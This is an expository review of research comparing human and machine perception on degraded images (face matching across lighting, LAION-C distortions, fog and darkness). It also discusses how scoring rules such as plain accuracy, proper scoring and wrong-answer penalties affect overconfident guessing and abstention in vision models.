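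The comparison with drug trials fails because VisAlign's first stage penalises the ability that the second stage is meant to find, whereas a toxicity test does not penalise a drug for being effective. In the dark-room example, the human label would be 1% "elephant" and 99% "cannot tell" if everyone who was not confident chose to abstain. A machine that gives "elephant" 95% and "cannot tell" 5% is at a Hellinger distance of 0.82 from that label, even if the trial has shown that its 95% is perfectly calibrated. The worst average distance on degraded pictures was 0.767 among the networks trained from scratch and 0.777 among those pre-trained on ImageNet. A threshold strict enough to exclude unsafe models could therefore exclude superhuman ones before anyone tests them.

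How often this would happen depends on the threshold, which the appendix does not specify. The paper suggests a reliability score of zero as the minimum for an acceptable model. With c = 450, none of the networks that Lee and colleagues trained from scratch or pre-trained on ImageNet reached it. The best score was about −29,000, which corresponds to 66 wrong answers on 900 pictures. The second stage also remains a proposal. VisAlign's public test set covers only the comparison with people, and the appendix describes no dataset for the controlled experiments.

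Another difference is that toxicity harms the patient whatever the doctor believes, while the harm from a confident answer depends on what people do with it. A confident "elephant" on an unrecognisable picture could mislead a ranger who can't check it, or warn a driver in time. A safety test could measure such harm more directly by using images that contain no information about the class, such as fully black pictures and photographs of empty rooms. Confidently naming an animal in one of these images is a mistake however good the model's perception is, so the test would not penalise superhuman perception. The dark-room trial already includes empty rooms and records every confident error, so it could test safety and superhuman ability together.

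## Claims of superhuman perception under changed lighting

The dark-room trial that Lee and colleagues describe is still a proposal, but researchers have compared people and machines under other lighting changes and on other kinds of damaged images. Some report that the machines did better.

Such a result supports a claim of superhuman perception only if the correct answers don't come from people's answers to the degraded images. People and the machine must also classify the same images, or random samples from the same collection, because images differ so much in difficulty. People also need enough time to look, and about as much practice with the degradation as the machine has had.

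The lead must also be larger than luck would produce. If two equally good observers, each right 65% of the time, classify 100 separate images each, their scores will differ by at least ten points about one time in six. With 1,000 images each, a difference that large would almost never happen.

### Matching faces across changes of light

In *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans*, O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues compared students with seven algorithms from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a US government competition. The task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. One was taken under controlled lighting, like a passport picture, and the other under uncontrolled lighting in a place such as a corridor. The algorithms' results date from 2005, so the technology the study tested is now out of date.

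The algorithms did much worse when the lighting changed. When they wrongly matched only one in 1,000 pairs of different people, the median algorithm recognised 42% of the true matches, compared with 91% in the competition's test with controlled lighting.

The competition had 128 million pairs, far too many for people to judge, so the researchers used an older algorithm to select easy and difficult ones. It scored the similarity of each pair using principal components analysis, which describes each picture by a limited number of patterns of variation. Pairs showing the same person counted as difficult if they scored more than two standard deviations below the average for such pairs, and pairs showing different people if they scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The easy pairs came from the opposite extremes. All the faces were Caucasian, and both faces in a pair had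 the same sex, so nobody could use race or sex to tell them apart.

In the main experiment, 49 students saw 120 easy and 120 difficult pairs for two seconds each. They rated every pair from 1 (sure that it was the same person) to 5 (sure that it was not). An observer who accepts weaker resemblances can recognise more true matches but will also accept more pairs of strangers. The researchers therefore plotted the proportion of true matches accepted against the proportion of strangers accepted for every possible cut-off. This produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is higher for a more accurate observer.

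On the difficult pairs, three algorithms were more accurate than the students and four were less accurate. On the easy pairs, six algorithms did better than the students, and the seventh did better only at cut-offs where it accepted few pairs of different people as matches. O'Toole and colleagues suspect that the algorithms exploited subtle similarities between the images in the easy pairs. The result on the difficult pairs is more impressive, because pairs that mislead one algorithm may well mislead others too.

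The study meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. The competition's organisers knew who was in each photograph, and people and machines judged the same pairs. The time limit doesn't seem to have held people back, since another 22 students with unlimited time did no better, although a third group given half a second did clearly worse.

The algorithms had more opportunity to practise than the people did. Their developers could use extra training photographs, and two of the three winning algorithms drew on several pictures of each individual, which may have taught them how a face varies with the light. *Human versus Machine Performance* (O'Toole, 2006) describes an attempt to give people a similar advantage by showing 77 participants one face from each difficult pair five times beforehand, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

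The study also gives no statistical test of the algorithms' lead. An algorithm that is right 80% of the time in the long run would typically score between 73% and 87% on 120 pairs, so a narrow lead could be luck. And the students were judging strangers, as a security guard has to, but when the light changes, people recognise familiar faces much more reliably than unfamiliar ones.

Phillips, O'Toole and Narvekar (2008), in *Humans versus Algorithms*, added algorithms from the Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2006. They again concluded that machines could compete with people across changes of illumination, and found that both handled changes in image quality about equally well. In one comparison from that test, 26 students rated 80 pairs on which about half of eight algorithms had been right. One algorithm beat the students and two did about as well. Choosing pairs this way sets the algorithms'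 average accuracy at about half, so the result is weak evidence of who would do better on all pairs.

O'Toole (2011) reviewed this work in *Face Recognition by Humans and Machines* and concluded that people and machines may be roughly comparable when the changes in illumination are "not too extreme". The experiments therefore don't show that a machine can recognise a face in a picture too dark for people.

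O'Toole also reports that the best algorithm alone had an error rate of 12%, and that statistically combining the judgements of all seven reduced it to 6%. Adding the human ratings reduced it to 0.3%. The test was too small to distinguish 0.3% from 1%, but such a large improvement means people were using information that the algorithms missed, even the algorithms that outperformed them.

These results are about two decades old, so they can't show how people compare with the face-matching systems of 2026. That would require a new test of people and current systems on the same pairs.

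### A checkerboard of light and dark tiles

LAION-C, the 2025 benchmark by Li and colleagues, provides a more recent comparison. They invented six distortions that models were unlikely to have met among their training pictures from the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
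- Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard divides it into a grid of 14 by 14 tiles and makes them alternately lighter and darker.

They applied each distortion at five levels to 4,368 photographs in 16 classes, such as dog, boat and chair. They tested 58 vision models on the resulting images and two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a random sample of those images.

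For the human side of the comparison, 19 students gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory experiment. They sat in a dark cabin with their chins on a rest, looked at each image for 2.5 seconds, and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They all used the same type of monitor, which removes the uncertainty about screens that affects the online studies. The warm-up used other distortions so that the students could not get used to the ones in the test. They could earn a bonus for each block in which they got over 90% right, but the average score was far lower, at 47%.

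The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. The second column shows the best of the 18 models whose scores the paper lists, and the last column shows a network trained on the distortions.

| Distortion | Best listed model | Best person | Average person | Network trained on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% | 89.8% |
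| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% | 67.4% |
| Vertical Lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% | 96.8% |
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% | 80.6% |

The Luminance Checkerboard is the distortion closest to a change of lighting, and it produces one of the models' largest leads over people. The best model, the Vision Transformer ViT-L, scored 35 points higher than the best person. Ten of the 18 listed models beat that person, including GPT-4o (80%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (84%). ResNet-50, an older network, scored 23%.

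The 35-point lead is too large to be luck, since the best person's score comes from 300 images and has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. The small number of people is a greater weakness. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so about six people saw the checkerboard. A random group of six has a 53% chance of including nobody from the top tenth of the population. The result shows that ViT-L is far better than ordinary students at this task, but not how it compares with exceptionally good viewers.

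The checkerboard's design may explain part of the gap. At the mildest level, the tiles are 50 steps lighter or darker, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Adding the same number to every pixel in a tile changes its brightness but not the differences between its pixels, so a program can still use those differences. The method loses information only when pixels reach the end of the scale. If a tile becomes 150 steps lighter, for example, every pixel that was above 105 turns white. The accuracy of ViT-H, a larger Vision Transformer, fell from 91% at the second-strongest level to 57% at the strongest, where the shift is 150 to 255 steps.

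Li and colleagues suggest that Vision Transformers do well here because they process an image in small patches and can handle light and dark regions separately. It doesn't seem to matter whether the patches line up with the tiles. The tiles are 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide picture, but ViT-L uses 14-pixel patches. Three models with 16-pixel patches scored only about 70%.

The students had to make out the dark tiles next to much lighter ones on a monitor, and they couldn't adjust the brightness. In the dark-room trial, people could adjust it. The experiment shows that the best models get much more from a checkerboard image than people do in a brief look, but people with image-editing software might do considerably better.

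### Where people keep up

People and the best models did about equally well on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, with differences small enough to be due to chance. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, people beat every model. These three distortions destroy local detail or add misleading detail, so the viewer has to recognise the object from its overall form.

Other researchers still consider people more robust than AI. Shen and colleagues found that people did better than AI across the whole range of more ordinary damage, such as blur and noise. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) write in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that AI vision lacks robustness to image distortions and relies more on texture than on shape. In their tests, ChatGPT-4o recognised only 15% of abstract shapes embedded in scenes, which they say people recognise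 effortlessly.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of models and tasks. On LAION-C, ResNet-50, the main baseline used by Lu and colleagues, averaged 20%, people averaged 47%, and the strongest model averaged 67.5%. Saying that "AI" is more or less robust than people therefore means little without specifying the model and the kind of damage. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models may have overtaken people on the three distortions where people kept up.

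### Can the benchmark be solved?

Some of the distortions are so strong that they might have left nothing to recognise. To check this, Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on 336,000 distorted pictures made from ImageNet's training photographs. Its accuracy on Vertical Lines rose from 51% to 94%, compared with 44% for the average person. About half of these images, then, still contained information about the class that the average viewer didn't use.

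Li and colleagues call the trained network's scores an upper bound that no normal model should be expected to reach. But ViT-L exceeded that bound on the checkerboard, scoring 98.6% without the additional training, compared with the trained network's 97.8%. An ideal observer might also do better than the trained network.

The trained network did worst on Stickers. At the strongest level, where the patches cover about 92% of the object, it got 14% right, compared with 6% for guessing. A better network might score higher. With Geometric Shapes, it got 74% right when the shapes covered 93% of the object.

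The paper's tables give different accuracies for ViT-H on Geometric Shapes before the additional training. One gives 64%, while the results for the five levels in another average only 12%. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but the accuracy after training is roughly the same in both tables, and that accuracy shows that the images were solvable.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

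Two observers with the same accuracy can be wrong about different images. Error consistency measures how much their mistakes overlap. It uses the same kind of kappa (κ) that measured agreement between VisAlign's workers, but counts two observers as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong.

Suppose a person and a model each classify 60% of the images correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of the images. If the actual figure is 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images.

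Li and colleagues give a κ range of 0 to 0.4 for people and the various models in their text, but 0.15 to 0.45 next to the chart. They conclude that even models that match or beat people use different strategies. This is plausible, but κ also depends on accuracy. If a person is right about 53% of the checkerboard images and a model about 99%, they can agree on at most 54% of them. They would agree on 52.9% if their mistakes were independent, so κ can't exceed about 0.02, even if the person also gets wrong every image the model gets wrong.

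Pooling all five damage levels has the opposite effect. It raises κ because both observers will be right about most of the mildly damaged images and wrong about many of the badly damaged ones. The reported range therefore isn't a clear measure of how similar the strategies are. Comparing a person with a model of similar accuracy at a single level would be more informative.

### Networks that trained on the damage

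Machines had beaten people on some distorted images several years before LAION-C. For *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues collected 82,880 human answers in a laboratory, mostly from five or six people per experiment. The participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and chose one of 16 classes. They were more robust than three standard networks to most of the twelve distortions. Their lead was small for reduced contrast, the closest of the twelve to a change of lighting.

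The researchers then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted pictures. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, but the advantage barely carried over to other distortions. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes each pixel by a random amount. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on one was close to chance on the other. Networks trained on eight kinds of picture got only 11% to 14% right on a type of noise left out of their training. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got over 70%.

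The specialised networks' results show that the distorted pictures contained more information than people used in a fifth of a second. These results are weak evidence of superhuman perception, because the networks were trained on huge numbers of pictures with the same damage, while the participants got no comparable practice.

Training on larger datasets later narrowed the gap between networks and people on unfamiliar distortions. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness. Two of them surpassed people on an overall measure across 17 datasets. None came close to people on low-pass filtered images, which look blurred, so a network can score higher than people overall and still do much worse on one type of distortion.

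### Recorded race in X-ray images

Machines can use information in medical images that experts apparently can't see. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from such images. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient from another group. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

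Networks predicted race from chest X-rays with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99, and between 0.96 and 0.98 when tested on X-rays from a different collection. The researchers report that networks could still predict race from corrupted, cropped and noisy images.

The machines' ability to recognise race in these images would be a striking case of superhuman perception if radiologists had tried the same task and failed. Banerjee and colleagues state that clinical experts can't do it, but they list no experiment that tests this. Their reason is that medical images contain no known, reliable sign of race. Radiologists also don't routinely learn their patients' race, so they have had little chance to practise. The statement may well be true, but the study doesn't measure how much better the machines do than radiologists.

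The original class is also unusual here. The researchers treat racial identity as a social, political and legal construct, so an X-ray can't show it in the way that a photograph shows an elephant. The networks must be using something that goes along with it. The researchers tested several candidates:

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Breast density alone | 0.54 |
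| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Chest X-rays without bone-density features | 0.94 to 0.96 |

None of these candidates explains the result by itself, but a combination of them, or something the researchers did not test, still could. The networks also succeeded on other collections, so they probably did not rely only on the habits of one hospital, such as the way its staff mark the images.

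### Other explanations for a machine's lead

A machine can score higher than people because it had extra training, because people had too little time or answered more cautiously, or because it used a shortcut, a clue in the data that has little to do with the object. The table shows which of these explanations each design rules out.

| Comparison | Extra training | Too little time | Different caution | Shortcuts |
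|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Toole and colleagues, faces | No | Largely | Yes | Partly |
| Geirhos and colleagues, specialised networks | No | No | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues, checkerboard | Largely | Partly | Yes | No |
| Banerjee and colleagues, X-rays | No | No human test | No human test | Partly |

Li and colleagues made the greatest effort to exclude training on the same damage. LAION-C differs from LAION, a collection of web images on which many models train, by about 70 on a standard measure, compared with only about 40 for ImageNet-C. However, Li and colleagues suggest that some models do well on Stickers and Geometric Shapes because they learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures during training. That wouldn't explain their lead on the checkerboard, which hides nothing behind other objects.

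Viewing time matters most for the comparison with the specialised networks of 2018, because people had 200 milliseconds to see each image. A short exposure can't explain results in which people did better than the networks, as Shen and colleagues found with the same viewing time. With faces, people did as well in two seconds as with unlimited time. Li and colleagues chose 2.5 seconds partly to keep the experiment short, and nobody has shown that more time wouldn't help. Someone searching for a dog among hundreds of stickers might well need longer.

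Shortcuts are a particular problem for Stickers and Geometric Shapes. Li and colleagues think that models probably use the background when little of the object is visible. A model that identifies a boat from the water around it hasn't been shown to recognize boats that people can't. The checkerboard leaves both the object and its background in the picture, so the experiment doesn't show which one the models used. Researchers could test this by placing the same objects on unrelated backgrounds before adding the tiles.

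Forced choice removes the effect of differences in caution, because a person who sees little must still name a class. The ratings in the face experiment do the same, because the ROC curve covers every cut-off. But a forced answer doesn't show whether the observer recognised anything. Li and colleagues told GPT-4o and Gemini to give their best guess if they were unsure, and published some of the models' reasons. For a mosaic made from a photograph of a fish, Gemini answered "dog" and described the animal's head and front legs.

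## Confident guesses on images that show too little

Calling the fish a dog didn't lower Gemini's score, because plain accuracy gives a refusal the same zero as a wrong class. This scoring gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess, but it doesn't fully explain confident guesses. Some vision-language models are more than 80% confident about which object a uniformly grey image shows, although only about one in four of those guesses is right.

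### What a guess earns under plain accuracy

Suppose a test with ten equally common animals gives 1 point for the original class and 0 for any other response. On a fully black image, naming an animal earns 0.1 points on average and "cannot tell" earns 0. If the test has 800 clear photographs and 200 black ones, a model that recognises every clear animal and answers "cannot tell" to the black images scores 800. A model that also recognises every clear animal but answers "elephant" to all the black images scores about 820, so it ranks higher despite making about 180 false statements about images that show nothing.

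*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, because abstaining always scores zero and the most likely answer has some chance of being right. Of the ten popular language model benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives an answer with invented details. None of the ten tests degraded images, but ImageNet-C, which does, uses the same right-or-wrong grading.

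In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly all of them and had an error rate of over three quarters. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Developers use such scores to choose training data, designs and methods, so they can end up releasing models that tend to guess.

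Plain accuracy encourages guessing more strongly on half-readable images than on black ones. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a guess on a black image earns only 0.001 points on average. If a dark photograph has a 40% chance of showing an elephant, answering "elephant" earns an average of 0.4 points, whether the model reports 40% confidence or 99%, because accuracy doesn't depend on confidence.

### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

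The log score and the Brier score are common proper scoring rules, which on average reward a forecaster for reporting what it believes. Let qₖ be the probability that a model reports for class k, and let oₖ be 1 for the original class and 0 for every other class. The penalties are then

log penalty = −ln(q of the original class)

Brier penalty = Σ (qₖ − oₖ)²

A lower penalty is better. The table compares two reports for a black image when the ten animals are equally common. One gives each animal 10%. The other gives "elephant" 95% and divides the remaining 5% among the other nine.

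| Penalty | 10% for each animal | 95% for "elephant" |
|---|---|---|
| Log, if the original was an elephant | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| Log, if it was another animal | 2.30 | 5.19 |
| Log, average over all black images | 2.30 | 4.68 |
| Brier, if the original was an elephant | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| Brier, if it was another animal | 0.90 | 1.89 |
| Brier, average over all black images | 0.90 | 1.70 |

Across all black images, reporting the base rates gets a smaller average penalty than the confident report under both rules. The confident report gets a much smaller penalty when the image comes from an elephant, but black images of other animals are nine times as common, and the model can't distinguish them from the elephant images.

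The same holds when the image contains some information. If the true chances are pₖ, the average Brier penalty is

Σ (qₖ − pₖ)² + 1 − Σ pₖ²

Only the first sum depends on the report, and it is zero when the report matches the true chances. For the grey smear that is an elephant 60% of the time, a rhinoceros 30% and a bear 10%, reporting those figures gives an average penalty of 0.54. Reporting 99% for "elephant" and 0.5% for each of the others gives 0.79. Both reports have the same accuracy, 60%, because "elephant" is the top answer in each.

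All these calculations treat the original class as correct. The blackened elephant image is still labeled "elephant", but the best answer assigns each animal a 10% probability. The reward for guessing on black images therefore comes partly from how answers are scored, and evaluators can remove it without replacing the labels.

However, a proper scoring rule rewards a model for predicting whatever labels are in the answer key, so it doesn't determine which labels to use. If the key consisted of human answers, a model would score best on the elephant image with pixel values from 0 to 3 by answering "cannot tell", even if it could make out the animal.

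Developers already commonly train classifiers with the log penalty, which they call cross-entropy. But a network trained only on clear photographs is never penalized for being confident about a black image. Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy also pushes language models towards calibration. They reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

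### Penalties for wrong answers

The user of a wildlife camera may want one name or "cannot tell", not ten probabilities. In that case, an evaluator can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 point, answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) With a penalty of 1, the score of the model that guessed on 200 black images drops from 820 points to 640, while the model that abstained keeps its 800.

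School exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adapt to it. Otherwise, a model that does well under one penalty may do badly under another.

For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard in which the model produces two answers and abstains if it judges them inconsistent. Without any stated penalty, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of the questions to 14%, but also reduced its right answers from 49% to 42%. Accuracy counts only right answers, so it fell despite the larger drop in wrong ones. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done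 better by refusing every question.

These were text questions, and the safeguard might work less well on images. It catches a model that guesses differently each time, but it would miss one that answers "elephant" to every dark image. Dodge and Karam found that networks put most badly distorted photographs into one or two dog breeds.

Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), another study of text rather than images, reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Changing the size of the reward shifts the balance between right answers and avoided errors.

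### VisAlign's reliability score

Lee and colleagues also penalise wrong answers in VisAlign's reliability score, but the points for other responses depend on whether more than half of viewers named the original class. Evaluators can change this cut-off.

| Model's response | Most people recognise the animal | Most people do not |
|---|---|---|
| Original class | +1 | 0 |
| Another class | −c | −c |
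| Abstention | 0 | +1 |

On a recognisable picture, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. For c = 450, the threshold is 450/451, or about 99.8%. VisAlign is too small to check whether a model's answers are that reliable. Ruling out an accuracy of 99.8% or lower at the 5% significance level would take about 1,350 correct answers in a row, but the test set has only 900 pictures.

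A model also has to predict whether people will recognise the picture. Let r be the chance that most of them do, and suppose that the model's answer has the same chance p of being right either way. Answering earns rp − c(1 − p) on average, and abstaining earns 1 − r. Answering is therefore better only if

r > (1 + c(1 − p)) / (1 + p)

The table shows how large r must be for two values of c. "Never" means that abstaining is better even if people are certain to recognise the picture.

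| Chance that the answer is right | r needed with c = 9 | r needed with c = 450 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 73% |
| 99.8% | 51% | 95% |
| 99% | 55% | Never |
| 95% | 74% | Never |

The first row shows that, for any value of c, even a model that is always right should abstain whenever it predicts that most people will fail.

Whether that is a defect depends on what the score is for. The rule suits a ranger who wants to check every answer by eye. But Lee and colleagues say they chose the points mainly by the consequences of the model's decision, and a right answer is often most useful when people can't work it out themselves. I therefore think the rule is a defect in a measure of reliability.

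The special rule isn't needed to discourage guessing either. If the score treated every degraded picture as recognisable, a calibrated model would still abstain on a black one, because its 10% chance of being right is far below the 99.8% needed to justify answering. Giving a point for abstaining makes more sense for VisAlign's pictures of trucks and donkeys, for which every animal on the list is wrong.

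A program that abstains on every picture without looking at it can also do well. Abstaining is always right for 400 of VisAlign's pictures, including the trucks and donkeys, so the program would score at least 400, whatever the value of c. That is well above the minimum score of zero set by Lee and colleagues. They tested 40 combinations of network and abstention method trained from scratch, and 32 scored less than 400 even when wrong answers carried no penalty. The score should be reported with a second figure, such as the share of clear pictures that a model names correctly.

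Lee and colleagues also found that models closer to the human labels tended to have higher reliability scores, and concluded that this closeness can serve as a proxy for reliability. Some of the correlation comes from how the two measures are defined, since both improve when a model abstains on pictures that people can't recognise.

### Five models in fog

In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used an evolutionary search to create images that people could not recognise but that networks assigned to familiar classes with almost complete confidence. These images came from a deliberate search for failures, so fog is a more ordinary test.

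*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* adds simulated fog to 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Fog weakens the light from an object and adds light of its own, and both effects grow with distance. If J is the brightness of an object z metres away and B the brightness of the fog, the camera records

I = J × t + B × (1 − t), where t = e^(−3.912 z / V)

V is the visibility in metres, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. The experimenters lowered it in eight steps from 250 m to 1.95 m. For an object 10 m away, t is 53% at a visibility of 62.5 m, 8% at 15.6 m and 0.7% at 7.8 m. At 1.95 m, t is about two billionths, which leaves a difference far too small for an ordinary image file to store. The object has then disappeared from the pixel values too, and no classifier could recover it.

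A red box, added after the fog, marked one object in each picture, and the models had to choose the object's name from four options. Gemma-4-E2B was tested on only the first 600 pictures and Qwen3-VL-4B on only the first 400. The table shows the results at a visibility of 1.95 m. The last two columns come from separate runs that included a fifth option to abstain, phrased in two ways.

| Model | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
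|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 68% | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 25% | 38% | None given | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 29% | 79% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 84% | 61% | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing gives 25% accuracy, and always picking the option that is most often the marked object gives 29%. Four models did no better than guessing, but their average internal confidence was 68% to 84%. Their accuracy had fallen halfway to chance by a visibility of 12 to 14 m, while their internal confidence had not fallen halfway even at 1.95 m, less than a sixth of that visibility.

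In lighter fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. At 62.5 m visibility, a right answer had a 98% chance of having higher confidence than a wrong one. This fell to 89% at 15.6 m and to 53%, close to a coin toss, at 1.95 m. A high confidence threshold would have given users little protection in the murkier images. At visibilities of 15.6 m or less, in fog and in simulated water, the model's answers with at least 90% confidence were right only 45% of the time.

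Asking for caution didn't help. In a follow-up with 300 of the pictures, the experimenters told two models to give a low confidence rating if the image was too unclear to be sure. At 1.95 m, Qwen3-VL-2B reported an average confidence of 96% and InternVL3.5-2B reported 90%, although they were right about a quarter of the time.

SmolVLM2 has better results in the table, but it was hesitant on all images, including clear ones. It classified 85% of the clear pictures correctly with an average internal confidence of 70%, and it chose "I cannot tell" for 96% of them when the prompt offered that option. Its abstention in thick fog is therefore weak evidence that it detects the fog.

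### Uniformly grey images

The experimenters also replaced each picture with a uniform grey image but kept the red box and the question. Accuracy was between 24% and 30%. The four confident models' internal confidence averaged 69% to 84%, and their stated confidence averaged 65% to 99%.

The confident answers on grey images are the study's clearest evidence of unjustified confidence, because they are unjustified whether the standard is the original class or human perception. People see nothing in a grey image, and an ideal observer could use only the base rates. The answers matched the original class of the missing picture about as often as guesses would. A calibrated model would have reported a confidence of roughly 25% to 30%.

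In an earlier version of the test, models scored only 11% to 16% on the grey images. The wrong options were too often common objects such as people, so models that tended to pick common objects did worse than chance. To fix this flaw, the experimenters matched how often each object appeared as a right and as a wrong option in the main study.

### How the prompt offers abstention

The four models that were confident when they had to choose an object usually abstained when the prompt gave them that option. At a visibility of 7.8 m, they chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% to 97% of the pictures. When the option was worded "I don't know" instead, Qwen3-VL-2B abstained much less often, while Gemma-4-E2B abstained about as often as before. The table shows Qwen3-VL-2B's results as the fog thickens.

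| Visibility | Accuracy without an abstention option | Chose "I cannot tell…" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 93% | 64% |

Scoring by plain accuracy would discourage a developer from letting a model abstain. At 15.6 m, Qwen3-VL-2B gets 74% right when it must name an object. If it abstains on 44% of the pictures, it can get at most 56% right.

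A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer changes the comparison. At 7.8 m, forced answers score 0.38 − 0.62, or −0.24 per picture. With the option to abstain, the model answers for only 15% of the pictures, so its score can't fall below −0.15, which is still better than forced answering. At 15.6 m, forced answers score 0.48, and the option helps only if at least 93% of the remaining answers are right. A prompt that makes a model suitably cautious in thick fog can therefore make it too cautious in thinner fog.

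The form of the question matters even more than the wording of the option. In a second task, the models had to say whether the object in the box was, for example, a dog. At 7.8 m, the four confident models abstained on at most 10% of these questions, even though "I cannot tell" was an option. At 1.95 m, they answered "No" to nearly every question, with an average internal confidence of 92% to 100%. They may have meant that no dog was visible, but the test counted "No" as a statement about the hidden object, and half of these answers were wrong. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* concludes that an abstention option works as a cue and that its effect does not reflect a stable ability of the model.

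### How thick is ImageNet-C fog?

Judged by the remaining contrast, severity levels 1 to 5 of ImageNet-C fog correspond to a visibility of about 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m. None reaches the range in which the five models failed. Even at level 5, four of the models were right 94% to 97% of the time, and SmolVLM2 was right 85% of the time. Testing only at these levels would make all five appear to cope well with fog and would provide almost no evidence about when they should abstain.

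The conversion to metres is rough. The experimenters had planned to use a different measure of contrast, but it made level 5 look clearer than level 1, so they replaced it after seeing the results. ImageNet-C fog also does not thicken with distance, and the equivalent visibility at a single level varies by a factor of six to eight between pictures. Choosing among four objects is much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, so the fog may still hide what a classifier needs on the original benchmark.

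*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* has no human baseline, so it doesn't show at what visibility people would have failed. This matters at 7.8 m, where a nearby object may still be faintly visible, but not for the grey images. If most people could recognise the object, abstaining would be a mistake under the human standard. The visibility figures in metres also depend on distances that a program estimated from single photographs, although an error that scaled all distances equally would not change the factor of six.

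### Darkness and other damage

In Ferdous's test with food photographs, darkness had a similar effect to thick fog. Qwen2-VL-2B was reduced to guessing on the darkest photographs, but its internal confidence fell by only 6 percentage points, making it almost as insensitive to darkness as its stated confidence. The other model, SmolVLM, dropped from 97% to 42% accuracy and rarely gave a usable confidence figure.

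Under most types of milder damage, Qwen2-VL-2B's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. A right answer usually had more than a 90% chance of having higher internal confidence than a wrong one, compared with about 50% for stated confidence. On the darkest photographs, the figure for internal confidence was 62%, with a margin of error that included 50%. In the fog study, Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence dropped to 61%, while its internal confidence stayed at 84%. Neither kind of confidence is dependable enough to use on a new model without testing.

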